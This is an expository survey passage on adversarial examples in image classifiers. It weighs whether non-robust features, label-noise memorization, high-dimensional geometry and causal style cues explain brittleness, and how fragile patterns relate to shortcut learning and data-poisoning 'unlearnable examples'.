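To estimate how common bugs are, Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of each attacked network from new starting weights. They measured how far the copies' average output moved between the original picture and the altered one, and divided this by the typical distance between real pictures of the two classes. A score near 1 means the copies also respond as if the class had changed, while a score near 0 indicates a bug specific to the attacked network.

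The table gives the share of successful CIFAR-10 attacks that scored below 0.10. Crawford and colleagues did not report every combination.

| ℓ∞ budget | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% |

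For an ordinary network, standard PGD finds mostly bugs at the smallest budget and almost none at the usual 8/255. Bugs still exist at 8/255, where Nakkiran's attack found one for nearly every picture. Crawford and colleagues suggest that predictive patterns do most to shape the loss during training, so the gradient leads towards them once the budget is large enough to alter them. Whether adversarial examples look like features or bugs therefore depends a good deal on the search method.

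The middle column concerns sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that looks for weights at which the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly. It made bugs much rarer at small perturbation budgets but did not make the predictive features less fragile. The average ℓ2 change needed to alter those features was 0.38 both with and without the method, compared with 1.61 after adversarial training. Training can therefore reduce bugs without reducing the fragility of the features, which would be odd if the two weaknesses were the same thing.

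This measure assumes that features are whatever transfers between networks of the same design. It would therefore count a blind spot shared by all five networks as a feature, and a useful pattern learned by only one of them as a bug. A second test makes the assumption more plausible. Crawford and colleagues applied the random crops, small rotations and colour changes that they had used in training to both kinds of adversarial example. A pattern learned from pictures altered in these ways should survive the same changes. After the changes, 95.1% of the ordinary adversarial examples kept their target label, while 85.7% of the non-transferring ones went back to the correct label.

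### Black squares and white squares

Nakkiran also constructed a problem in which the data contain no fragile pattern. Each image is the same size as those in CIFAR-10 and is either all black (every pixel value −1) or all white (+1), with random noise of up to 0.1 added to each value. The task is to identify the colour, and 10% of the labels are wrong.

The sign of the average pixel value solves this problem very robustly. Every value in a white square is at least 0.9, so an attacker who may change each value by less than 0.9 cannot make the average negative. But when Nakkiran trained a standard network on 10,000 squares until it reproduced 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 was enough to flip its classification of almost every test square. The same network had been robust after one pass through the data. It learned the right rule first, then lost its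 robustness while memorizing the wrong labels.

Some loss of robustness was unavoidable. All pixel values in white squares lie between 0.9 and 1.1, so any two white squares differ by at most 0.2 per pixel. Any network that memorizes one white square as "black" therefore has an adversarial example within 0.2 of every other white square, namely the memorized square. The drop from 0.2 to 0.01 is a further failure, which depends on how the network classifies inputs between its training points.

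*Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (2018) proves more generally that any method that fits its training data perfectly must have abundant adversarial examples if there is any label noise, even when its overall accuracy approaches the best possible. As the data grow, mislabelled points appear in every neighbourhood, each surrounded by a small region of wrong answers. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) extends the result to large enough finite samples and to any distribution of inputs confined to a bounded region. It also proves that the inductive bias of a particular family of models can make them much more vulnerable than memorization alone requires, which is consistent with the gap between 0.2 and 0.01.

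Engstrom and colleagues welcomed the squares as a neat demonstration, and pointed out that the network stays robust if there is no label noise or if training stops before it overfits. They take this as more evidence that the data matter. But the relevant property of the data here is label noise, and a mistaken label is not a predictive pattern. We cannot tell from the squares how much of the brittleness of networks trained on photographs comes from overfitting to label noise.

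### Does the definition exclude anything?

Nakkiran's more basic complaint was that the definition of a non-robust feature is "vacuous" because every data distribution has some. For the squares, we can construct one as follows. Let $f$ be the average pixel value, which is as robust as a feature can be. Let $f'$ equal $f$ on any picture whose values all lie within 0.1 of −1 or of +1, and equal $-f$ on every other picture. On the data, $f'$ and $f$ are identical, so $f'$ is just as useful. But $f'$ is non-robust, because an attacker can flip its sign by pushing one pixel slightly out of range. The same construction works on any robust feature.

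The published reply to Nakkiran does not address this objection, although Engstrom and colleagues conceded to Goh, who had found a related loophole, that a more precise definition is still needed. The relabelling experiment does exclude $f'$ in practice. Nudging one pixel out of range adds nothing that resembles the other class, so a new network could not learn to classify ordinary squares from it. The experiment therefore supports a claim only about the fragile patterns that networks actually learn, and the definition covers more than those.

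Which features are predictive depends on the learner as well as the data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that non-robust features are of little use to networks trained in ways other than ordinary classification, such as by filling in hidden parts of a picture. Networks trained in these ways on robust features were still largely brittle, and the paper concluded that robust features alone might not be enough to make a network robust. Crawford and colleagues dispute a similar conclusion drawn from ordinary training on the "robustified" pictures. At a budget of 8/255, only 9.6% of successful attacks on their network scored below 0.10, so in that case most of the remaining brittleness came from non-robust features that had survived the filtering.

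### One network copying another

In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) questioned whether the relabelling experiment shows anything specific to perturbations. He trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes, so that it still made many mistakes, then had it label all 50,000 training pictures and discarded those it labelled correctly. A new network trained on the remaining 18,768 unaltered pictures, with their wrong labels, reached 49.7% accuracy on the real test set.

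In a stranger experiment, Wallace trained a network on handwritten digits and used it to label photographs of clothes, so that a dress might be labeled an "8". A new network trained only on the clothes and these labels classified 91.04% of real digits correctly. Wallace considers both experiments forms of *distillation*, in which one network learns to imitate another from its outputs. The labels carry information about the first network even when they are wrong, and a second network can learn from them without adversarial perturbations.

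In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues accept the term but reject the objection. They argue that the second network must be copying features rather than weights, since it can have a different architecture, and that those features would help on real test pictures only if they were useful. For example, a half-trained network might call a horse on grass a "frog" because it associates green with frogs, and a network trained to imitate it would learn the same association, which is often correct. They could argue better from Nakkiran's examples. Every label on those examples also matches the first network's answer, yet a new network trained on them does not learn to classify ordinary pictures. If matching answers were enough for imitation, his examples would have worked as well as ordinary adversarial examples.

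Wallace's experiments still weaken the inference that a network that learns successfully must be using *fragile* features. The color green and the outline of a digit are not fragile, and a network can pass on knowledge of such robust features through wrong labels, as in the leak that Goh measured in the random set. This objection is much weaker against the deterministic set, where robust cues point to the wrong class.

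### Errors on a sphere

Other explanations start from geometry and do not require fragile patterns or wrong labels. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), first titled *Adversarial Spheres*, studies a network that has to classify points by which of two concentric spheres they lie on. The spheres are in 500 dimensions and have radii of 1 and 1.3, so a point's distance from the centre always determines the correct answer.

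After training on 50 million points, a network made no errors on 20 million new ones. An attack that could move points only along their own sphere still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point on the inner sphere. The closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. These adversarial examples are legitimate members of their class, so the usual idea that an attack pushes an input away from the data does not apply.

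A simpler network shows what went wrong. It squares its inputs, and its decision boundary is an ellipsoid:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{500}\alpha_i z_i^2=1,$$

where the $z_i$ are the point's coordinates along the ellipsoid's axes. To classify both spheres perfectly, every $\alpha_i$ must lie between $1/1.3^2\approx 0.59$ and 1. After training on a million points, the network again made no errors on 20 million new ones, although most of its 500 values of $\alpha_i$ were outside this range. A random point has a little of its length along every axis, so values that are too high and too low cancel out. An attacker can move the point until most of its length lies along a few bad axes. With unlimited training data, the same network learned 500 correct values and had no adversarial examples.

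Gilmer and colleagues also proved that any classifier with some errors on the inner sphere must have them close to almost everything. If it is right with probability $p$, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt n},$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The reason is that nearly all of the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator, whichever way one draws the equator. Even if the errors are packed into a single cap around one pole, a cap that covers 1% of the surface reaches almost to the equator. In 500 dimensions, a 1% error rate puts the average point within about 0.10 of an error. Doubling that distance would require an error rate of roughly 1 in 600,000.

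### Errors in noise

Photographs don't lie on spheres, but random noise around a photograph nearly does. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used this to carry the argument over to real pictures. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value of a picture, and suppose the classifier gets a fraction μ of the noisy versions wrong. If its decision boundary is flat, the nearest error lies at a distance of

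$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

With σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, the distance to the nearest error is 0.23. The distance to a typical noisy picture depends on the number of dimensions, which does not appear in the formula. In the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, this distance is 5.54, more than twenty times the distance to the nearest error. A classifier that occasionally fails under heavy noise must therefore also fail under a tiny crafted change, even if its boundary has no odd kinks.

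Real networks have curved boundaries, but Ford and colleagues found that most test images on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet came close to this prediction. When noise with σ = 0.08 was added to a photograph of a panda, the network classified it as a "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. From that rate, the formula predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. The fit is not always this close. An attack that could choose any wrong class found an error for the same panda at 0.024.

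Ford and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples and errors in noise are "two manifestations of the same underlying phenomenon". Noise is a distribution shift, so this connects brittleness with one kind of failure outside the training data, but through the distance to the decision boundary rather than reliance on a wrong cue. The formula is compatible with the feature account because it takes the error rate as given. It gives how near the errors must be, but does not explain why the network makes them or why another network makes the same ones.

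### How much space does a class take up?

Some theorems about adversarial examples apply to every classifier, even a perfect one. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) proves that in high dimensions, almost every point is close to any set that is not too small. So if each class is spread thinly enough over the space of possible images, most images in it must be close to a region assigned to another class.

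Real classes are not spread out like that. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) fitted the tightest box they could around each class in three image datasets, aligning the box with the directions in which the class varies most. The boxes filled a vanishingly small share of the space, and as image resolution rose, that share shrank faster than exponentially with the number of dimensions. With these volumes, the theorem's lower bound on the probability of an adversarial example was negative, and therefore uninformative. The volumes are rough estimates, because the researchers had to make many altered copies of each original to get enough images for the calculation.

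Attacks still became easier at higher resolution. On pictures of vegetable seeds, the mean squared change per value needed to fool one classifier 90% of the time fell tenfold as resolution rose from 64×64 to 400×400 pixels. The total ℓ2 length of the change about doubled, because there were 39 times as many values. High dimension evidently matters, but Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

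Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, moved the question from the data to the network. They asked how large a region of picture space a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. To sample this region, they started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network was confident that the noise was, say, a cat. They then computed the *participation ratio* of the samples,

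$$d_{PR}=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2},$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance along the $j$-th principal direction. It equals 1 if all the variation is along one line and 3,072 if it is equal in every direction of CIFAR-10's space.

Photographs of one class scored about 10, while the region that an ordinary network assigns to that class scored about 3,060. A region that extends in nearly every direction passes close to nearly every picture, which would explain why an attacker only ever needs to change a picture slightly. In a simplified model, the region is an ellipsoid with $d$ dimensions in a space of $D$ dimensions. The squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid, counting only the directions at right angles to it, averages $(D-d)/6$, which is about 509 when $d$ is 20 and 2 when $d$ is 3,060.

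Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had regions of lower dimension, down to about 250 for the most robust. Salvatore and colleagues argue that fragile features alone could not explain this, because robust networks seem to shrink the whole region and not just ignore certain patterns. Similarly, in CLIP, a network that matches pictures to captions, the region for a string of gibberish was as high-dimensional as the region for "a photo of a bedroom". No photograph is labeled with that gibberish, so patterns that predict the label cannot account for the region's high dimension.

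However, the correlation between dimension and robustness is weaker evidence of a causal link than it looks. If a network is brittle, a tiny change to random noise is enough to make it confident, and the search stops there. The resulting samples are still almost pure noise, which varies equally in every direction and so has a participation ratio near the maximum. A high participation ratio therefore partly measures how easily small changes fool the network. To show that dimension is a cause, someone would have to reduce it without training against perturbations and check whether the network becomes more robust.

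### What the equation with shortcuts leaves out

A network that uses grass to recognize cows relies on a cue that works on most pictures of cows. A perturbation that does not transfer to other networks contains no such cue, and memorizing a wrong label helps with only one training picture. Geirhos and colleagues describe four nested levels of rules, in which this memorization counts as overfitting rather than shortcut learning. A theory that equates brittleness with shortcuts therefore cannot explain either case.

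The spheres case is harder to classify. The ellipsoid rule works on new data from the same source and fails on points where the intended rule would still work, so it strictly meets the definition of a shortcut. But the network was using the right cue, distance from the centre, and measuring it inaccurately. If "shortcut" covered every rule that is slightly off somewhere, brittleness would be a shortcut by definition, but so would any imperfect approximation.

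Bugs, the adversarial examples that predictive features don't explain, are of little use to attackers who cannot see a network's weights, since those found by Nakkiran's attack hardly transfer to other networks. The standard attack also rarely exploits bugs in ordinary networks at the usual limit on perturbation size. But an attacker who can see the weights can fool an ordinary network almost every time using bugs alone. The case for treating adversarial vulnerability as a kind of shortcut learning therefore has to rest on the adversarial examples that do transfer.

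## Is a non-robust feature a shortcut?

Adversarial examples that transfer between networks usually alter patterns that predict the label. Many researchers call these patterns shortcuts. Whether the term fits depends on how it is defined and on whether the patterns still predict the label when the data change.

### Two ways for a feature to fail

A non-robust feature fails when an attacker changes each picture slightly, whereas a shortcut fails when the pictures come from a different source, even if nobody has tampered with them. The definition of a non-robust feature compares its usefulness on ordinary pictures with its usefulness under attack, and both numbers belong to the original source. Testing for a shortcut requires a third number, the usefulness of the feature $f$ on the new source $\mathcal{D}'$:

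$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}'}[\,y\cdot f(x)\,].$$

Nothing in the mathematics ties this number to the result under attack, and a small example shows how far apart they can be.

Suppose the label $y$ is +1 or −1 equally often, and an attacker can change each feature by at most 0.2. Feature *n*, like a faint texture, equals 0.1*y* plus noise with standard deviation 0.02. Feature *s*, like a background, is always +4 or −4, and its sign agrees with $y$ in 95% of pictures.

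The usefulness of *n* is its average agreement with the label, 0.1, divided by its root mean square, $\sqrt{0.1^2+0.02^2}\approx 0.102$, which gives 0.98. The attacker can turn 0.1 into −0.1, which changes the usefulness to −0.98. For *s*, the average agreement is 4 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 3.6, and dividing by its root mean square, 4, gives 0.90. The attacker can only lower 3.6 to 3.4, which leaves 0.85. Now suppose the backgrounds change so that *s* agrees with the label only half the time, while *n* stays the same.

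| Feature | Ordinary pictures | Under attack | After the background shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| *n* (faint texture) | 0.98 | −0.98 | 0.98 |
| *s* | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0 |

A feature can be non-robust without being a shortcut, and a shortcut can be robust. A classifier that uses the sign of *n* is almost never wrong unless it is attacked, in which case it is almost always wrong. A classifier that uses the sign of *s* is right 95% of the time, with or without an attack, but its accuracy falls to chance when the backgrounds change.

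But the result for *n* depends on the shift. If the new pictures come from a poor camera that adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to both features, the sign of *n* is right only 58% of the time, while the sign of *s* is still right 95% of the time. Feature *n* is therefore a shortcut with respect to the poor camera but not with respect to new backgrounds, so a claim that a feature is a shortcut needs to specify the shift.

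The next table places some real cues, for a change of scene or source.

| | Still predicts the label after the change | Stops predicting it |
|---|---|---|
| A small perturbation cannot reverse it | The shape of an animal | Grass behind a cow; the position of a star or moon in the toy pictures |
| A small perturbation can reverse it | Fragile patterns in CIFAR-10, when the change is to a newly collected test set | Faint compression traces that go with the class only in the training pictures |

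Some of these placements are judgements rather than measurements. The CIFAR-10 entry rests on the networks that learned from wrong-looking labels, which also scored well above chance on the separately collected CIFAR-10.1. The table also classifies the cues themselves, not how well a network detects them. A tiny perturbation can't turn a meadow into a beach, but it may easily fool a network that detects meadows by their fine texture. A single wrong answer can then involve both shortcut learning and adversarial vulnerability.

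### Counting an attack as a shift

One way to connect the definitions is to treat the attacked pictures as data from a new source. Geirhos and colleagues list adversarial attacks among tests for shortcuts and describe them as worst-case data specific to one model. They add that a successful attack indicates that "something akin to shortcut learning may be occurring".

On this reading, every useful non-robust feature is a shortcut, since it works on ordinary pictures and fails on attacked ones. But the grass is also a shortcut, and small perturbations don't affect it, so non-robust features are only one kind of shortcut and the two terms still differ in meaning. Whether a feature is a shortcut would also depend on the attacker's budget. With a budget of 0.05 instead of 0.2, feature *n* would keep half its usefulness under attack.

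Researchers have not agreed on a definition of a shortcut. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, list three: a feature that fails under distribution shift, a feature whose link to the label is not causal, and a feature that is adversarially brittle. They credit the third to Ilyas and colleagues, whose formal definition is of a non-robust feature. Li, Gai and Zhang propose comparing two features on pairs of pictures where the features conflict, to see which feature leads the network to make more errors.

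They prove that if some feature determines the label perfectly, any network that is right sometimes but not always has a shortcut relative to that feature. The network's answer can usually serve as the shortcut, since it separates some pictures that belong together and groups some that do not. This definition is so broad that errors of every kind reveal a shortcut, including those caused by brittleness.

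### Superficial cue or legitimate signal?

Geirhos and colleagues called adversarial examples "at least partly" a consequence of shortcut learning, because invisible changes alter highly predictive patterns. The features that they say make shortcuts possible include fine-grained patterns that people can barely see. A comment on the paper by Ilyas and colleagues went further. It described their theory as a special case of a principle that researchers on distribution shift already accepted: models fail on new data because they rely on superficial correlations. On this view, an adversarial attack is the worst case of a distribution shift.

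Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) gave a similar explanation in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*. Natural data contain many correlations between image and label, and nothing in training discourages a network from using those that might not hold later.

Ilyas and colleagues consider the same patterns legitimate signal, because ordinary training treats equally predictive features alike. They therefore call adversarial vulnerability a "human-centric phenomenon", which arises because people expect a network to use the same features they do.

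In their reply to the comment, Engstrom and colleagues agreed that small perturbations are only a small part of what models should withstand. They added that finding other useful but incomprehensible features would support their thesis. They objected mostly on historical grounds, saying that most researchers had treated sensitivity to noise as a flaw that better models would not have, rather than tracing it to useful features.

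Despite their different vocabulary, both sides hold that networks use whatever predicts the label, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". They differ over the word "superficial". If it means "unlike the features people use", Ilyas and colleagues would accept it. If it means "likely to stop working on new data", then calling a non-robust feature superficial is a prediction that the definition of such a feature does not support. Feature *n* fits that definition and still predicts the label when the backgrounds change.

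### The causal reading

Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2021) argue in *CausalAdv* that fragile patterns are spurious in the causal sense. They divide the causes of a picture into *content*, which determines the label, and *style*, which does not, and assume that the two are independent. Style can still carry information about the label once someone has seen the picture. Suppose a picture has a green tint, which could come from a green frog or from green light. If the light was white, the picture probably shows a frog, even though the lighting has no effect on which animal is there.

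A network that learns to predict the label $Y$ from the picture $X$ can pick up such associations. In symbols, with $s$ running over the possible styles,

$$P(Y\mid X)=\sum_s P(s\mid X)\,P(Y\mid X,s).$$

An invisible perturbation can hardly change the style itself, the factor $P(s\mid X)$. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the attacker exploits the other factor, the association between style and label, and that networks are vulnerable because they rely too heavily on it. They explain the experiment with wrong-looking labels the same way, saying that a network can do well on the test set without using genuine content, as long as the association is the same there.

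The argument is largely circular. Zhang and colleagues drew their causal diagram from background knowledge rather than inferring it from data. They assign the invisible patterns to style because perturbations do not change what people decide. This makes human judgement the test of what counts as content, and Ilyas and colleagues dispute that test.

The diagram also fits the evidence badly. If style and content are independent and only content determines the label, a feature that measures only style has zero usefulness. Yet the experiment with wrong-looking labels indicates that some fragile patterns predict the label by themselves. Grass does not fit the diagram either, because it appears behind cows more often than behind most other things.

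Zhang and colleagues used this reading to derive a defence that makes a network respond the same way to natural and attacked pictures. It improved robustness on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a 100-class version of CIFAR-10. But as they point out, it closely resembles existing forms of adversarial training, so its success does not favour the causal explanation over the others.

In *Demystifying Causal Features on Adversarial Examples and Causal Inoculation for Robust Network*, Kim, Lee and Ro (2023) looked for causal features in adversarial examples. They used instrumental variables, a technique from economics for estimating a causal effect when hidden factors influence both cause and outcome. The features they estimated were closely related to the correct prediction. If they are right, an adversarial example still contains causal evidence for its true label, but even an adversarially trained network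 may fail to use that evidence.

### Which changes do fragile patterns survive?

Yin and colleagues gave the best-known demonstration that natural pictures contain useful patterns people can hardly see. Any picture is a sum of waves, from slow ones that describe broad areas of light and dark to fast ones that describe fine detail. Yin and colleagues removed all but the fastest waves from ImageNet pictures, then trained and tested a network on what was left. These pictures were so faint that they had to be amplified to make anything visible. The network's top guess was still right about 50% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among the 1,000 classes. When they instead kept only the slowest waves, which left simple blobs of colour, a network was right more than 30% of the time.

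These experiments show that the information is there and generalizes to new pictures from the same source, but not how much an ordinary network relies on it when all the other information is available too. Fine detail and non-robust features are also not the same thing. Yin and colleagues found that attacks on an ordinary network spread their changes across all frequencies, and that the network was sensitive to added noise at all but the lowest ones. Removing fine detail, for instance by JPEG compression, therefore does not make a network robust.

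Yin and colleagues' tests on corrupted pictures show how such detail fares under a shift. They used networks with a milder filter, which removes only the slowest waves and so pushes the network towards finer detail. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the severities of each corruption.

| Pictures and network | Unaltered | Fog | Low contrast | Shot noise | Defocus blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
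| ImageNet, ordinary | 76.2 | 57.2 | 44.5 | 42.9 | 50.2 |
| ImageNet, slowest waves removed | 75.0 | 64.6 | 49.1 | 38.4 | 44.1 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 96.3 | 90.0 | 82.3 | 67.7 | 84.6 |
| CIFAR-10, slowest waves removed | 93.8 | 88.1 | 78.1 | 53.7 | 74.9 |

On ImageNet, the filter improved the network's performance in fog and low contrast, which mainly disturb low spatial frequencies, and worsened it under noise and blur, which do more damage to fine detail. On CIFAR-10, it hurt performance in every condition, but much less in fog than under noise. Fine detail therefore behaves like a shortcut when new images are blurred or noisy, but on ImageNet it behaves like the more reliable cue when they are foggy.

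Mouton and colleagues test non-robust features more directly in their medical experiments. They tested the networks they had trained on adversarial examples with random target labels on medical images with altered contrast, noise, blur, compression and other corruptions. Accuracy fell to only slightly above chance on four of the five datasets, but stayed high on the fifth, which contains chest X-rays with or without pneumonia.

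Mouton and colleagues note that they tested only artificial corruptions of 32×32-pixel images and did not train the networks to handle them. They would like to see a test on independently collected data, the kind of shift that revealed the pneumonia classifier's weakness in other hospitals. On CIFAR-10.1, where the images are new but not degraded, the fragile patterns mostly remained predictive. The results so far suggest that these patterns often fail when something overwrites fine detail, but provide little evidence about what happens when the hospital or the scenery changes.

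Fragile cues may also mislead a network on unaltered pictures. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) compared an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one of the same design on 50,000 ImageNet pictures. The ordinary network was right and the adversarially trained one wrong on 10.0% of the pictures, while the reverse was true for 4.3%.

The researchers then removed fine detail. The ordinary network's accuracy fell from 100% to 23.7% on the pictures that only it had classified correctly. A milder filter raised its accuracy from 0% to 31.8% on the pictures that only the other network had classified correctly. With the same filter, it still classified 85.1% of the pictures that both networks had got right. Zhang and colleagues infer that fine detail had helped the network classify the first group of pictures and misled it on the second.

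This evidence is weaker than it looks because the researchers chose both groups by the networks' answers, so accuracy could only fall from 100% in one group and rise from zero in the other. Any two networks also disagree about some pictures, so part of the 4.3% is probably ordinary disagreement. Cropping 2% off the edges moved 738 of the 2,140 pictures out of the misleading group and brought 873 new ones in, as you would expect if many of them were borderline cases.

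The misleading detail also differed from a typical adversarial pattern. When Zhang and colleagues transplanted it into other pictures, the model gave them the same wrong label in only 0.17% of cases. The general point is still sound, because a useful feature agrees with the label only on average and can be misleading in a particular picture without any attack or distribution shift. For example, the absence of grass is misleading when a cow is on a beach.

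### Usefulness to other ways of learning

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* takes its title from a different test. Li and colleagues reasoned that a truly useful feature should help a network whatever method it learns by. They used the recipes of Ilyas and colleagues to make one set of training pictures with mostly robust features and another with mostly non-robust ones. They then trained networks on each set in four ways:

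- *Supervised learning* uses the labels, as in ordinary classification.
- *Contrastive learning* teaches a network to give similar descriptions to altered copies of the same picture.
- *Masked image modelling* teaches it to fill in hidden parts of a picture.
- A *diffusion model* learns to remove noise from a picture.

The last three are *self-supervised*, meaning they need no labels. To measure what the networks had learned, Li and colleagues froze them and trained a simple linear classifier on their outputs. They divided its accuracy on ordinary test pictures by the accuracy the same method reached with unmodified training pictures. A score of 1 would mean that the modified training pictures worked as well as the originals.

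On CIFAR-10, the robust set's lowest score over all four methods was 0.791, with contrastive learning, where the non-robust set scored 0.433. The non-robust set's lowest score was 0.307. The gap between the two sets was wider on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes. With supervised learning, the robust set scored 0.880 and the non-robust set 0.645. With a diffusion model, the robust set scored 0.861 and the non-robust set only 0.141. The lowest scores were 0.672 for the robust set and 0.134 for the non-robust set.

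Adversarial examples followed the same pattern. Those made for a supervised network often fooled supervised networks of other designs but rarely fooled a network of the same design trained by another method. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are "paradigm-wise shortcuts", meaning that they are useful only within one training method.

This is a new sense of the word, because the learning method changes while the source of the pictures stays the same. A pattern could be a reliable sign of a horse in every collection of photographs and still fail the test because a method that does not use labels is unlikely to learn it. A method that learns by rebuilding its input reduces its error most by learning features that vary a lot. In the worked example, the variance of the background *s* is about 1,500 times that of the faint texture *n*, so such a method would learn *s* and neglect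 *n*. The background would pass as a real feature and the texture would fail, even though it is the texture that stays predictive when the background changes.

Contrastive learning does not reconstruct images, so it needs a different explanation, which may lie in the training data. In the non-robust set, an image's visible content does not match its label, and nothing in training without labels favors the faint pattern over that content.

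The experiment limits what Ilyas and colleagues can claim, because their definition refers only to images and labels, not to the learner. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) treats the result as a difficulty in extending the feature theory beyond supervised learning. *Natural Jammers* cites it as evidence that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to supervised objectives. That description is fair if it isn't taken to mean that the features fail on new data, which Li and colleagues did not test.

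### When the meaning changes and the answer does not

In an ordinary adversarial example, the picture still shows the same thing and the network's answer changes. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, studied the opposite failure, in which someone changes what a picture shows and the network's answer stays the same. They call this *excessive invariance*. Let $D(x)$ be the network's answer and $o(x)$ the answer of a reliable judge, such as a person. When someone changes the picture $x$ into $x^*$, the two failures are

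$$\text{excessive sensitivity:}\quad D(x^*)\neq D(x),\;\; o(x^*)=o(x),$$
$$\text{excessive invariance:}\quad D(x^*)=D(x),\;\; o(x^*)\neq o(x).$$

If the change to an image can be any size, the same picture can illustrate both kinds of error. Suppose a network labels a picture of a dog as a cat. The original could have been a dog, and the change switched the network's label to cat. Or the original could have been a cat, and the network's label stayed the same when the change turned it into a dog. Allowing only small changes usually removes this ambiguity, because a tiny change rarely turns a cat into a dog.

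To find such failures, Jacobsen and colleagues built a network that loses no information, so that they could run it backwards. It turns a picture's pixel values into an equally long list of numbers, and classifies the picture using only one of these numbers per class. They combined the numbers used for classification from one picture with the remaining numbers from another, then ran the network backwards to obtain a new picture.

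On ImageNet, the new picture looked like the one that had supplied the ignored numbers, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as it had given the other picture. The ignored numbers therefore contained almost everything a person would use to recognize the object. The network's error rate on ordinary pictures was 29.5%, close to the 28.7% of VGG19, a standard network. A search by gradient descent found the same weakness in a standard 152-layer network.

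Jacobsen and colleagues trace the problem to cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. It rewards a network for predicting the label but does not penalize it for failing to use other evidence about the label. If grass is enough to identify the cows in the training pictures, the loss does little to make the network use the animal's shape as well.

Their remedy trains a second classifier to predict the label from the ignored numbers, and trains the main network to prevent this. The evidence about the label then has to move into the numbers that decide the answer. In a test on digits where one added pixel identified the class, removing that pixel raised the error of the ordinarily trained invertible network from 0% to 57.1%. With the remedy, the error after removal was 34.7%.

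Excessive invariance is closely related to shortcut learning. A network that recognizes cows by grass alone will still label a picture of a meadow "cow" after the animal is removed. Excessive invariance is less closely related to brittleness, despite the title of Jacobsen and colleagues' paper, because the changes they made were far larger than any ordinary perturbation budget allows.

In some cases, reducing one of the two failures makes the other worse. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that networks trained to resist small perturbations were more vulnerable to invariance attacks than undefended ones, even when those attacks stayed within the perturbation budget. Adversarial training relies on the assumption that no change within the budget alters what a picture shows. Where that assumption is false, the network learns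 to ignore a change that matters.

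## Do imperceptible patterns act as shortcuts when they are added to training data?

It is hard to tell whether a fragile pattern in natural photographs is a shortcut, because nobody knows in advance which patterns a network will use or when they will stop predicting the label. Researchers can avoid this problem by adding a faint pattern to every training picture, chosen according to the picture's class, and leaving the labels correct. They then train a network on these pictures and test it on ordinary ones, which lack the pattern. Its accuracy should barely drop if it has learned what frogs and horses look like, but it should fail if it has learned the pattern instead.

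In most of these experiments the network fails almost completely. Much of the work comes from researchers who want to stop companies from training on photographs taken from the web without permission. They call the altered pictures *unlearnable examples* and the method an *availability attack*, because it makes the data unavailable for learning. They usually limit the alterations to the same ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. An attacker with that budget could erase the added pattern, so the pattern is a non-robust feature of the altered data, and a network that relies on it has learned a shortcut.

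### Renaming the labels

Nakkiran pointed out that the experiment with wrong-looking labels already implies this effect. In the deterministic set, every frog carries faint signs of a horse and has the label "horse", and a network trained on that set labels 43.7% of ordinary test pictures correctly. If every training label is moved back one place, the altered frogs have the label "frog" again. Training treats labels as arbitrary symbols, so the network would learn the same patterns as before but call a real horse a "frog". It would give 43.7% of test pictures the label one place too low, even though all its training labels were correct. Its accuracy would be 16.2%, the share of test pictures that the original network gave the label one place too high.

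In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) trained models on ordinary adversarial examples with their original labels, with perturbations limited to 8/255. Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 94.56% to 6.25%, worse than guessing. Random noise within the same limit lowered it only to 90.52%. On ImageNet, where they perturbed all the images in a class towards the same wrong class, accuracy fell from 66.56% to 1.45%.

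A score below chance means the network had learned something systematically wrong. After training on dogs with faint signs of a cat, it called ordinary cats "dogs". It classified 99.99% of the altered training pictures correctly but only 6.16% of the unaltered originals, which were therefore in effect adversarial examples for it. When Fowl and colleagues replaced the correct labels with the ones the attacked network gave, test accuracy rose to 75.69%. The faint signs of a cat are therefore a useful cue in ordinary photographs but a shortcut in this training set, where they are paired with a different label.

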